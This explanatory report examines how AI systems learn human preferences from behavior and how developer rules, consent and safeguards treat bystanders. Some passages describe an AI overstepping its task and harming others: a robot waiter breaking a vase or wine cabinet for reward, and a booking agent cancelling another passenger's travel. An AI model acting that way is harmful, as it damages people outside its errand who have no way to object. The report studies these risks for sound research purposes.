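Nobody can list every possible harm in advance. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for each dish it serves. In its hurry, it might knock over a cabinet of wine or track oil onto the furniture, because the reward doesn't account for either. People forget to include the condition of such things because they are used to it staying the same. Penalizing the robot for every change it makes would go too far. If someone wanted coffee, the robot might buy a cup of coffee rather than use the water and the coffee maker.

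Shah and Krasheninnikov's method treats the state of a room as evidence of what its occupants want, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. In their example, Alice sends her robot to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If Alice wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it already. If she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point, so the intact vase suggests that she cares about it.

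To put invented numbers on this, suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care, she would have had a 20% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing, so it would survive all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If she did care, it would almost surely survive. A robot that starts with even odds can then apply Bayes' rule:

P(she cares, given an intact vase) = 1 / (1 + 0.11) ≈ 0.90

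The strength of the evidence depends on how much danger the vase was in.

| Crossings | Chance of breaking it each time, if she didn't care | Chance it would survive them all, if she didn't care | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.64 | 61% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.11 | 90% |
| 30 | 20% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 | 53% |

The last row corresponds to a vase in a far corner, where Alice rarely walks. Shah and Krasheninnikov built a test room of this kind, and the robot learned little from the intact vase. The starting probability also matters. If only one person in ten cares about vases, ten crossings at 20% raise the probability that Alice does from 10% to just 51%.

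The full algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, handles many features of a room at once:

1. The engineer supplies a model of how the room works and a list of features, such as whether the vase is intact, and decides how many steps of Alice's past to consider.
2. The algorithm starts with a guess at how much Alice values each feature. It uses the noisy-choice formula to work out how likely she would have been to take each possible action.
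3. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have left the room as the robot found it.
4. It adjusts the values to make that total larger, then recalculates, until the total stops growing.

Ordinary IRL needs a record of what Alice did, but this method needs only a single observation of the resulting state. It assigns value to things that take effort to maintain. A vase stays intact in a busy room only if someone is careful, so the algorithm gives intact vases a positive value. Dust settles on the vase whatever Alice wants, so the algorithm infers no preference for or against dust.

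### From a price to a limit

The robot now has two rewards, one inferred from the room and one for its errand. Shah and Krasheninnikov simply add them:

robot's reward = inferred reward + λ × reward for the errand

Here λ (lambda) is a number the engineer chooses, which multiplies the errand's reward. Suppose the inferred reward drops by 2 points if the vase breaks, and walking around it loses 0.5 points on the errand. With λ = 1, the robot walks around. With λ = 5, the detour loses 2.5 points, so the robot breaks the vase. An impatient engineer can therefore set λ high enough that the robot breaks the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe the sum as a simple way to demonstrate the algorithm, and say that ideally the robot would notice the conflict and ask Alice.

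The method can also go beyond protection. If the robot finds a basket of apples beside a tree, it can infer that Alice wants apples, since someone must have put them there. If it then starts picking apples, Alice's past behavior has set one of its goals.

Shah and Krasheninnikov propose separating Alice's task, which is what she is trying to do, from what they call the frame, which is what she wants to stay the same while she does it. The robot would follow its own errand, respect her frame and ignore her task. They expect the frame to be largely the same for many people, so a robot might learn it by observing people whose tasks differ. They also suggest treating the frame as a set of constraints. Combining these ideas would come very close to the position defended here, but in 2019 they were proposals for future work.

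The original tests used tiny grid worlds in which the robot knew the consequences of every action. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the method to simulated robots with moving joints. They trained neural networks to guess what happened just before a given moment, and could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of it. But the method infers the task a person was doing, which a robot that only protects bystanders would ignore. The lined-up shoes that Jeon and colleagues described in 2020 are the same kind of evidence as that snapshot.

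A room also reflects the wishes of whoever had the power to arrange it. If bicycles have blocked a side entrance for years, the robot may infer that people want them there, even though a wheelchair user has been taking a longer route because nobody listened to her. Shah and Krasheninnikov give a milder example, in which Alice's messy room gives the robot no reason to value cleanliness. The method is therefore better at protecting what people have maintained than at detecting conditions they dislike but have been unable to change.

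### How developers' rules treat people who are not principals

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It defines a principal much as this report does, as a party whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. A separate category covers those whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation.

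If Claude negotiates for a buyer, it should be honest and considerate toward the seller but should not represent the seller's interests. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them as information but not obey them, because the sender has no authority over what Claude does.

Askell and colleagues rank avoiding harmful actions above being helpful to operators and users. But they want Claude to weigh these priorities together rather than apply them in strict order, except for a short list of things it must never do. Claude is therefore meant to give a third party's interests heavy weight in most cases, and only sometimes to treat them as fixed limits. This makes the rules more flexible, but third parties have a harder time knowing what protection to expect.

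OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version, organized around five values, on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, developers direct their applications and users direct the model's work. Care extends to other people affected by that work, but they have no part in directing it.

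The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and neither developers nor users can override them. Most are prohibitions, including one on causing direct physical harm to people, so they work much like the limits on the robot. Instructions in quoted text, web pages or the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority.

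The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. But the new version moves the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Side effects often fall on people who aren't using the system, so letting users switch off this protection is a poor choice. The change may matter little in practice, as Mowshowitz cites an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. He also notes that the description of the root rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information, which could help bystanders.

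OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. This departs from Russell's first principle, that a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. One reason for caution, from a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, is that a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The passage concerns users and future society, but the danger is at least as great with bystanders, who can rarely correct the model.

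Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The rules also concern people a model deals with or affects. A forum member whose votes helped train a reward model years ago may not be one of them, so her claim that she shouldn't have been used would need a different rule.

### Standards that people agree on

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these protections themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on them.

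People form preferences from reasons and values, but a number for how much someone wants an outcome doesn't include those reasons. A sum of such numbers may therefore not reflect people's welfare or whether what they want is acceptable. The sum is also too hard to compute at scale, and using it gives people an incentive to misrepresent what they want.

Adding up preferences also confuses what people want with what they think the rules should be. A student who is late for an exam may want the robot to bring her calculator as fast as possible, yet still believe that delivery robots shouldn't force pedestrians off the path. An engineer who records only how much she wants the calculator will count her as favoring a faster robot, even though she would vote for a slower one.

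Finally, people use AI for many purposes, so they don't need to agree on a single goal for all of it. They can agree on one standard for delivery robots and another for chatbots. The paper favors contractualist approaches, which look for principles that each person could accept. Under these approaches, a small gain for 200 parcel recipients doesn't automatically outweigh one student's loss of the ramp.

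On the campus, the manager, the groundskeeper, wheelchair users and parcel recipients might agree that the robot must slow down near people and stay off ramps and wet grass. Even someone who opposes the robots could accept these limits as better than none. Bystanders would then help write the limits, and nobody would have to estimate their wishes and add them up.

Agreement can be hard to reach, though. If the robot keeps running during the talks, the manager has little reason to compromise, but if it has to stay in its shed until everyone agrees, a single objector can keep it there. Somebody also has to decide whose stake is relevant, which is Baum's problem of standing again. The paper offers its arguments as a research agenda and doesn't claim to settle the matter.

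### Notice and a way to object

A limit is of little use to a bystander if she can't find out that a system has broken it or get anyone to put things right. The problem is growing with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or changing bookings without a person approving each step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company that runs the agent may have a complete technical record, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and nowhere to request a correction.

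Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources about agents to see which safeguards each one clearly described. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance material.

| Safeguard | Sources that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Controlled access to tools | 40 |
| Records for monitoring what the agent did | 37 |
| Points at which someone can stop the agent | 6 |
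| Independent checks of the result | 4 |
| Ways to undo or repair the action | 2 |
| Ways to challenge the action | 1 |

The gap between 37 and 1 is striking, especially since Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed technical sources. But they didn't test products, and a company may have a complaints process that its engineers never mention in public. They also didn't count how often agents affect third parties. The results show that people who write about agents pay far more attention to recording actions than to correcting them. This is a reason to worry about third parties, but it doesn't measure how companies treat them.

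Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need to know only which action involved her, on whose authority the agent acted, which organization is responsible and how to get a correction. She doesn't need the full technical record, which could expose other people's data.

### Learning about people in order to protect them

Protecting people requires some of the watching that they might object to. A robot can't avoid a pedestrian it hasn't detected. To leave enough room for a blind student, it may have to recognize a white cane, and its designers need evidence of how much room is enough. A robot that scans a living room for fragile objects may also record which medicines are on the table.

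Learning from bystanders' behavior can also blur the line between protecting people and taking direction from them. Suppose engineers film pedestrians and set a delivery robot's minimum distance from people at the point where most of them step aside. The pedestrians' behavior has then determined one of the robot's rules without their consent. They haven't chosen its errands, but those who are especially nervous around robots have helped make every delivery slower.

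One reply is that protecting bystanders takes much less data than learning their full set of preferences. A coarse depth sensor can detect a person-sized object without recording a face, and the robot can process the data locally and delete it within seconds. A robot moving at 1 meter per second and a pedestrian walking toward it at 1.5 close a 10-meter gap in 4 seconds, so the robot rarely needs to remember her for long. If the engineers want to learn a general rule from many people, differential privacy can limit how much any one person's records affect the rule. The law sometimes takes a similar approach, as in EU guidance on "silent parties", people whose data a payment service handles because someone else is its customer.

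This reply works well for avoiding collisions, but coarse data may not show a white cane, and no depth sensor can detect that a pedestrian is deaf and won't hear the robot coming. The university could avoid identifying anyone by having the robot give everyone as much room as the most vulnerable person needs. That would be simple and fair, but on a narrow path the robot might have to stop whenever anyone came near.

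Quick deletion also conflicts with the right to object. If the robot knocks a student over and then erases its data, she has no recording to support her complaint. It could save the last 30 seconds whenever it touches someone, but this wouldn't help a person who fell while jumping out of its way. Shi and DiFranzo cite research showing that keeping records for accountability can also raise concerns about surveillance. Probably no setting gives bystanders both the least recording and the best evidence, so the people at risk should have a say in the balance.

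Another reply is to let representatives set the rules. A disability organization could advise on safe distances and test them with volunteers, so that engineers wouldn't have to learn them from strangers. OpenAI consulted more broadly for *Collective alignment* (2025), surveying more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

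Representatives can give the robot a rule, but the robot still has to detect when the rule applies. A general survey can miss small groups with unusual needs. If one person in 500 uses a particular mobility aid, a random survey of 1,000 people will include about two, too few to learn much from. The university could invite such groups directly, but it would first have to know that they exist. People who already avoid the lawn because of the robots would be among the hardest to find.

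## Does watched behavior show what people want?

People who avoid the lawn because of the robots don't appear in the footage, and people who do walk past may have reasons the footage doesn't show. Both facts are problems for all three positions. A university that counts walkers' preferences has to estimate them correctly, and one that only protects walkers still has to notice what bothers them. Even a university that learns only from volunteers still learns largely by watching them.

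### A fence across the shortcut

The camera recorded 75 people walking around the lawn and 25 cutting across, which gave a reward gap of 1.1. Suppose a fence blocked the shortcut when 25 of the 75 came past. With only one option available, the noisy-choice formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the reward, so those 25 walks carry no information about the grass. The engineer should leave them out:

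P(around) / P(across) = 50/25 = 2, so the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69

As before, β is 1. If each second of delay still subtracts 0.05, the longest detour the robot will accept falls from 22 seconds to 14. For an 18-second detour, the robot would stay on the path under the first estimate but drive over the grass under the second.

The engineer can make this correction only if she knows about the fence and how many people encountered it. If she knows only that it stood there for part of the day, the same footage is consistent with very different preferences.

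| Walkers who met the fence | Free choices, around to across | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 to 25 | 1.10 |
| 25 | 50 to 25 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 25 to 25 | 0 |
| 60 | 15 to 25 | −0.51 |

Some barriers are harder to notice than a fence. A low curb stops a wheelchair user just as completely, but an engineer who can step over it may not think of it as a barrier. Other constraints discourage an option without removing it. If a guard fines people for walking on the grass, walkers are choosing between a detour and a fine, so the inferred gap in reward between the two routes partly reflects their wish to avoid the fine. A robot that learns this gap will avoid the grass even though the fine doesn't apply to it.

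### Habit and ignorance

Suppose 20 of the 50 people who freely walked around did so out of habit, because a fence stood there last year and they have never tried another route. Excluding them makes the choices 30 to 25 and narrows the gap to 0.18. But it is less clear that the engineer should exclude them, because they could have crossed, and someone content with her usual route does prefer it in a sense. It would help to know whether she would keep to it after learning that the fence was gone.

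Other people walk around because they don't know where the shortcut leads. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used simulations to study what happens when a system observes someone who is still learning but assumes she already knows her way. A simulated walker moved around a grid of 25 squares, with a hole to avoid and two squares that gave rewards. A second program used the walker's moves to infer which of 25 possible combinations of rewards was the true one, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. When the program wrongly assumed the walker had finished learning, it still gave the true combination a probability barely above 4% after 181 trips.

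The second program did much better when it allowed for learning, even if its settings for how the walker learned were wrong. In one set of tests, it gave the true combination a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings. Real people may not learn the way these simulated walkers did, but the tests show how much less accurate the program can be when it doesn't allow for learning.

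A learner's behavior can reveal more about what she wants than an expert's. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each is equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choice reveals nothing about which fruit she wants. A newcomer who presses the first button, gets a banana and switches to the second probably wanted an apple. Similarly, a new student who tries the shortcut once and returns to the path the next day tells the engineer more than someone who has taken the path for years. But to use this evidence, the engineer has to recognize the same student from one day to the next, which requires more intrusive tracking than counting walkers.

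### People who know they are teaching

If a person doesn't know that a machine is learning from her, she acts for her own purposes, such as getting to class. If she does know, she can also consider what the machine will do later, and this can change her behavior even if her preferences stay the same.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

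The people who thought they were teaching the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, but the two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. Those who thought they were teaching may have acted out of self-interest, since an AI that learned to make fair offers would pay them more in the later session. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told some participants that only other people would meet the AI, and these participants also rejected more unfair offers.

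The participants gave up very little money, however. Each participant's bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer gave up a 1-in-24 chance of 15 cents, or less than a cent on average. People might be less generous toward future users if teaching a machine cost them an hour's wages.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When participants played again, knowing that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one earlier kept rejecting unfair offers out of habit.

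Treiman and colleagues see this as a problem for systems that try to learn an unbiased picture of human preferences. Whether it is a problem depends on what the system is for. To predict which offers people accept, an engineer should use the choices of people who didn't know about the AI. An engineer who wants the AI to make offers that people consider right may learn more from the people who knew. A delivery robot's learned reward is closer to the second case. The woman who cuts across the grass because she is late, but thinks robots should stay off it, could show the robot the long way around if she knew it was learning from her.

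Fickinger and colleagues showed that deliberate teachers can also mislead, by exaggerating to pull a robot toward their own side. Behavior is therefore better evidence of what people want for themselves when they don't know about the machine. When they do know, it is better evidence of what they want the machine to do, unless they can gain by exaggerating. Even the uninformed group in these experiments knew that researchers were recording their choices, so real passers-by could differ more from deliberate teachers than this group did.

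### What people click and what they say they want

Online, researchers can compare what people do with what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided 10 coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to those from low-quality ones, but in the mock feed they had not reacted to high-quality posts any more often.

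We can't tell from the study how common this gap is. The final sample was 20 people aged 18 to 24, and the researchers had excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who did. The two tasks also encouraged different answers. In the first, a timer ran and participants were told to act instinctively, while in the second they could think about an ideal feed. It also takes less effort to give a coin to a science article than to read one.

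In the interviews, participants chose and ranked posts for an imagined user. On average, their feeds were less similar to a ranking by engagement than randomly ordered feeds were. But four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them were thinking as a social media company would. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable, so ignorance can distort deliberate choices too.

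Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared stated interests with clicks in a working news app. For 77% of 698 users, the category they read most over six months was among their stated interests. But popular categories appear on many people's lists, and when Park compared each user's clicks with the stated interests of another user chosen at random, the figure was still 62%.

The stated interests missed much of what people read beyond their top category. Suppose a user selects politics, business and sport, but mostly reads about politics, crime and celebrities. Her two lists share one of five different categories, which gives an overlap of 0.2. The average overlap in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the randomly matched lists. Part of the mismatch comes from a lack of data, since the third of users with the largest mismatch had a median of only two clicks. Among users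 with at least ten clicks, the overlap was 0.31.

Clicks may reflect the app's layout as well as users' interests, so they don't establish that the lists are out of date. About 65% of clicks came through the app's headline sections, and only 14% through category pages, where readers look for a subject themselves. Clicks on category pages fitted users' profiles better than clicks on headlines did. Someone who taps the top story because it is at the top is a little like the walker who meets a fence, although she can scroll past the story. Park concludes that platforms shouldn't use clicks alone as a measure of preference.

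### What a feed learns from reactions

If people click on things they don't want, a system that learns from clicks should show them more of those things. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

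Users rated the algorithm's choices higher than the recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they rated its choices lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the algorithm would get a lower rating than one from the recent tweets about 55 times in 100. But in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. An engineer who looked only at time spent would conclude that the algorithm served users much better, although users barely preferred its choices overall and liked its political choices less.

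The posts the algorithm selected were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile toward the other political side, by 0.24. They also left users feeling worse about people on that side. Those people are affected too, because a stranger's reactions to angry posts can influence what others think of them.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the 10 tweets each user said she most wanted to see. It had less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and fewer tweets came from the other side. This third feed may be a fair record of what users want for themselves, but it is no better for their opponents. The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per user, so a platform with millions of posts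 might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

Some kinds of online behavior fit people's values better than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then measured the correlation between each user's ranking of the values and the rankings implied by different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

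| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts she shared | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts she liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts she replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm favored | −0.23 | −0.04 |

For posts from the accounts people followed, the correlation was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. Following, sharing and liking all give a reasonable idea of someone's values, but replying gives almost none. One likely reason is that people often reply to disagree. In code the company published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore unintentionally lead the algorithm to show her more posts like it, and arguing with those strengthens the feedback loop.

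This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, shares and replies with usable labels, from 149 people. Only about 7% of engagements were replies, so the figures for replies are probably based on roughly 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say the proposed mechanism still needs an experimental test.

### What mouse movements reveal

Other evidence supports watching people to learn what they want. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how people read chatbot answers. On a website the researchers built, 59 paid online workers asked chatbots about subjects they chose from a list. About every tenth of a second, the site recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where on the screen the worker was looking. In 695 comparisons, workers saw two answers side by side and said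 which they preferred.

Reward models given only the text of the question and answers predicted the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A model that used mouse movements, gaze and the lengths of the texts predicted them 64% of the time. Removing the gaze data lowered its accuracy to 63%, and removing the mouse data lowered it to 61%.

Mouse movements help because people tend to read more of an answer they like. To read a long answer, they have to move the mouse onto it and scroll, so the mouse roughly follows their eyes. Short answers need no scrolling, and the model relied more on gaze for those.

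The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. When they skipped this step and used every measurement, accuracy was 61%, which is still a clear improvement over the text alone.

The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and another language model scored their answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions that used mouse movements and text lengths raised it by 0.35, but adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy.

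Surprisingly, training directly on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues explain that their training method gave more weight to predictions the reward model was sure about, while the workers hadn't said how sure they were. The reward model had also learned what mouse movements mean from the workers' stated preferences. The experiment therefore shows that once some people have explained what they prefer, their reading behavior can help predict other preferences, but it doesn't show that watching people can replace asking them.

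Tracking mouse movements is attractive to companies because nearly every user with a mouse produces them, while Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users ever give feedback such as a thumbs-up. They warn that their research might encourage more companies to track mouse or even eye movements without consent. A website can record mouse movements without turning on a camera or showing the user anything unusual, so a person could help shape a chatbot's reward just by reading.

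The workers in this study had consented, knew about the recording and had to rate every answer. People at home may behave differently. Someone who leaves an answer on the screen while she makes tea looks much like someone enjoying it, at least until the system learns to tell them apart.

### People also give answers they don't mean

Asking people what they want, instead of watching what they do, can also mislead, because a person may answer a question without having any opinion on it. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in two collections of ratings of the kind used to train chatbots. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One rater saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting from the chatbot, and scored it 10,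 50 and 100 out of 100.

People don't need a settled view on a greeting, but their ratings of dangerous requests varied too. One rater gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 points for harmfulness and gave another, worded differently, 0. When the researchers judged two requests equivalent, the same person's scores for them differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

These inconsistencies don't cancel out. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers take this to suggest that inconsistent answers make dangerous content look safer than people really think it is.

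A simpler explanation may be that a test of consistency favors strict raters over careful ones, since someone who gives every request 100 points is perfectly consistent, however little thought she puts into it. In that case, removing inconsistent raters would quietly exclude lenient people, which is a decision about whose views count as well as about data quality. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

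They don't recommend giving up on asking people. They suggest that a real preference tends to stay the same over time, survive changes in wording, fit with the person's related views and predict what she does. Most of these tests also work for behavior, but they require more than one observation. If a walker goes around the lawn in both March and June, on dry days and when she is late, she probably cares about staying off the grass.

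### When behavior is good evidence

Behavior is most reliable as evidence of what a person wants when she knows her options, can take any of them and soon feels the consequences herself. A commuter who has tried several roads loses time whenever she picks a bad one, so her usual route is better evidence of which road suits her than a questionnaire. The same goes for the distance people keep from a robot on a wide path. Choosing an account to follow is also fairly good evidence, because the person will see its posts for months. Reading to the end of a long answer is weaker evidence but still useful.

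Quick reactions to whatever a platform shows people are much worse evidence of what they want, particularly replies to political posts. Choices are also much worse evidence when the best option was blocked, expensive or unknown. More data doesn't correct these errors. If a fence blocks the route walkers prefer, observing a million of them only makes the wrong estimate of their preferences more precise.

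Behavior is least useful for learning what people want for others or what they think machines should do. A driver who takes a quiet lane shows that it suits her, but she may not want a planner to send everyone else down it. Forum votes have a similar limit. As WorldPM learned from more votes, it got steadily better at spotting mistakes but not at predicting people's subjective preferences.

The ambiguity of behavior most weakens the case for counting bystanders' preferences, which depends on knowing how strongly each person prefers one thing to another. Protecting people often requires less precision. A pedestrian who steps aside may be frightened or merely polite, but a robot does little harm by giving her more room in either case. The robot can still miss people who have learned to put up with a problem, because their behavior may look like contentment.

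At the lawn, the engineer could take down the fence, watch for a week and then ask a few dozen walkers whether they were sparing the grass, avoiding mud or doing something else. Telling people first could change how they walk, but waiting means recording them before any of them can agree.

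## Who is missing when only consenting people are counted?

The university could learn only from walkers who sign up first, so that it records no one before they agree. That would respect the people who stay out, but the learned reward would depend on who signs up. If the people who sign up want different things from those who don't, the reward will be wrong for the campus as a whole, an error statisticians call selection bias.

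### A town that wants quiet streets

In a town of 1,000 people, 400 want quiet streets and 600 want fast routes. A company asks them all to share their data so that a route planner can learn what the town wants. People who want quiet are warier of the company, so only 20% of them agree, compared with 50% of those who want fast routes. The company gets data from 80 people who want quiet and 300 who want fast routes, so people who want quiet make up 21% of the sample, compared with 40% of the town.

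With β = 1, the noisy-choice formula gives fast routes a reward advantage of ln(600/400), or 0.41, when everyone in the town is counted. When only the people who agreed are counted, the advantage is ln(300/80), or 1.32, more than three times as large. As with the fence at the lawn, collecting more data the same way would not correct this error.

The usual correction is inverse weighting, which divides each person's contribution by the consent rate of her group:

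- Each of the 80 people who want quiet counts as 1/0.2 = 5 people, which makes 400.
- Each of the 300 who want fast routes counts as 1/0.5 = 2 people, which makes 600.

This restores the true split only if the company knows each group's consent rate. It can't look the rates up, because it doesn't know what the people who refused wanted. If it guesses 30% for the quiet group instead of 20%, the 80 people count as 267, and the share wanting quiet comes out at 31%.

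A company is more likely to know consent rates by age or neighborhood. It then has to assume that the people who agreed resemble the rest of their group. For example, if half the town is over 50 and the company weights by age, the people over 50 who agreed represent that entire half.

| Age group | Want quiet | Want speed | Agreed, want quiet | Agreed, want speed | Estimated number wanting quiet |
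|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 300 | 200 | 60 | 100 | 188 |
| 50 and under | 100 | 400 | 20 | 200 | 45 |

Weighting by age gives an estimate of 233 people, or 23%, which is hardly better than no correction. Older people want quiet more often, but within each age group the people who want quiet are still the ones who refuse. Weighting also can't help a group in which nobody agreed, since there is no one to count extra.

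### When users say nothing

A similar gap appears in data from people who use a chatbot. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, but someone who doesn't may have liked it too and had no reason to copy it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate whether a user likes an answer from whether they take the trouble to react to it. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only when both are true.

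| | User is inclined to react | User is not inclined to react |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | copy | no copy |
| Dislikes the answer | no copy | no copy |

Let p be the probability that a user likes an answer and t the probability that she is inclined to react. If liking and reacting are independent for a given answer, then:

P(she liked it, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose p is 0.6. If a factual answer is one that people usually copy when they like it (t = 0.9), the formula gives a 13% chance that someone who didn't copy it liked it, so the missing copy is strong evidence of dislike. After a casual chat (t = 0.1), the chance is 57%, so the missing copy is almost no evidence.

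ImplicitRM trains one small network to estimate p and another to estimate t. It uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied answer is to belong in each of the three "no copy" cells. The chat answer above would count as 57% of a liked example and 43% of a disliked one. ImplicitRM then adjusts both networks to fit these partial labels and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the cell probabilities are correct, but that condition is hard to meet. If users copy 6% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 60% and be inclined to react to 10%, or like 10% and be inclined to react to 60%. The copies fit both explanations equally well, so the program needs something else to tell them apart.

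Wang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of answers with known ratings, simulating users who reacted to only some of the answers they liked. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true ratings and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating.

| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
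|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every missing reaction as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain inverse weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. It still treated missing reactions as dislike, and no choice of weights fixes that. In one safety test of chatbots trained with these rewards, the model trained with ImplicitRM gave safe replies 88% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained with the uncorrected reward.

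These are good results, but they don't come from real users' clicks. ImplicitRM also estimates t for each answer rather than each person, so it can account for people rarely copying casual chat, but not for some people rarely copying anything. If those people want different answers, the reward will still be skewed toward what everyone else wants. People who refused to share their data or never use the chatbot are left out of the calculation entirely.

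### Who agrees to share medical records

A low consent rate does not always cause a large error. For an average or a percentage, the error is:

share of people who did not agree × (result for those who agreed − result for those who did not)

In the town, 62% of people did not agree. Of these, 52% wanted quiet, compared with 21% of those who agreed, so counting only those who agreed gives an error of 0.62 × (21 − 52), or about −19 percentage points. The error would have been zero if the same share of both groups had wanted quiet.

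Measuring this error requires some information about the people who didn't agree. Hospitals often have it, so the best evidence comes from medicine. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. Only one compared opt-in and opt-out directly. In that study, researchers in South Australia who wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive a letter asking them to opt in or one allowing them to opt out. Under opt-in, 21% of the children's records became available, compared with 96% under opt-out.

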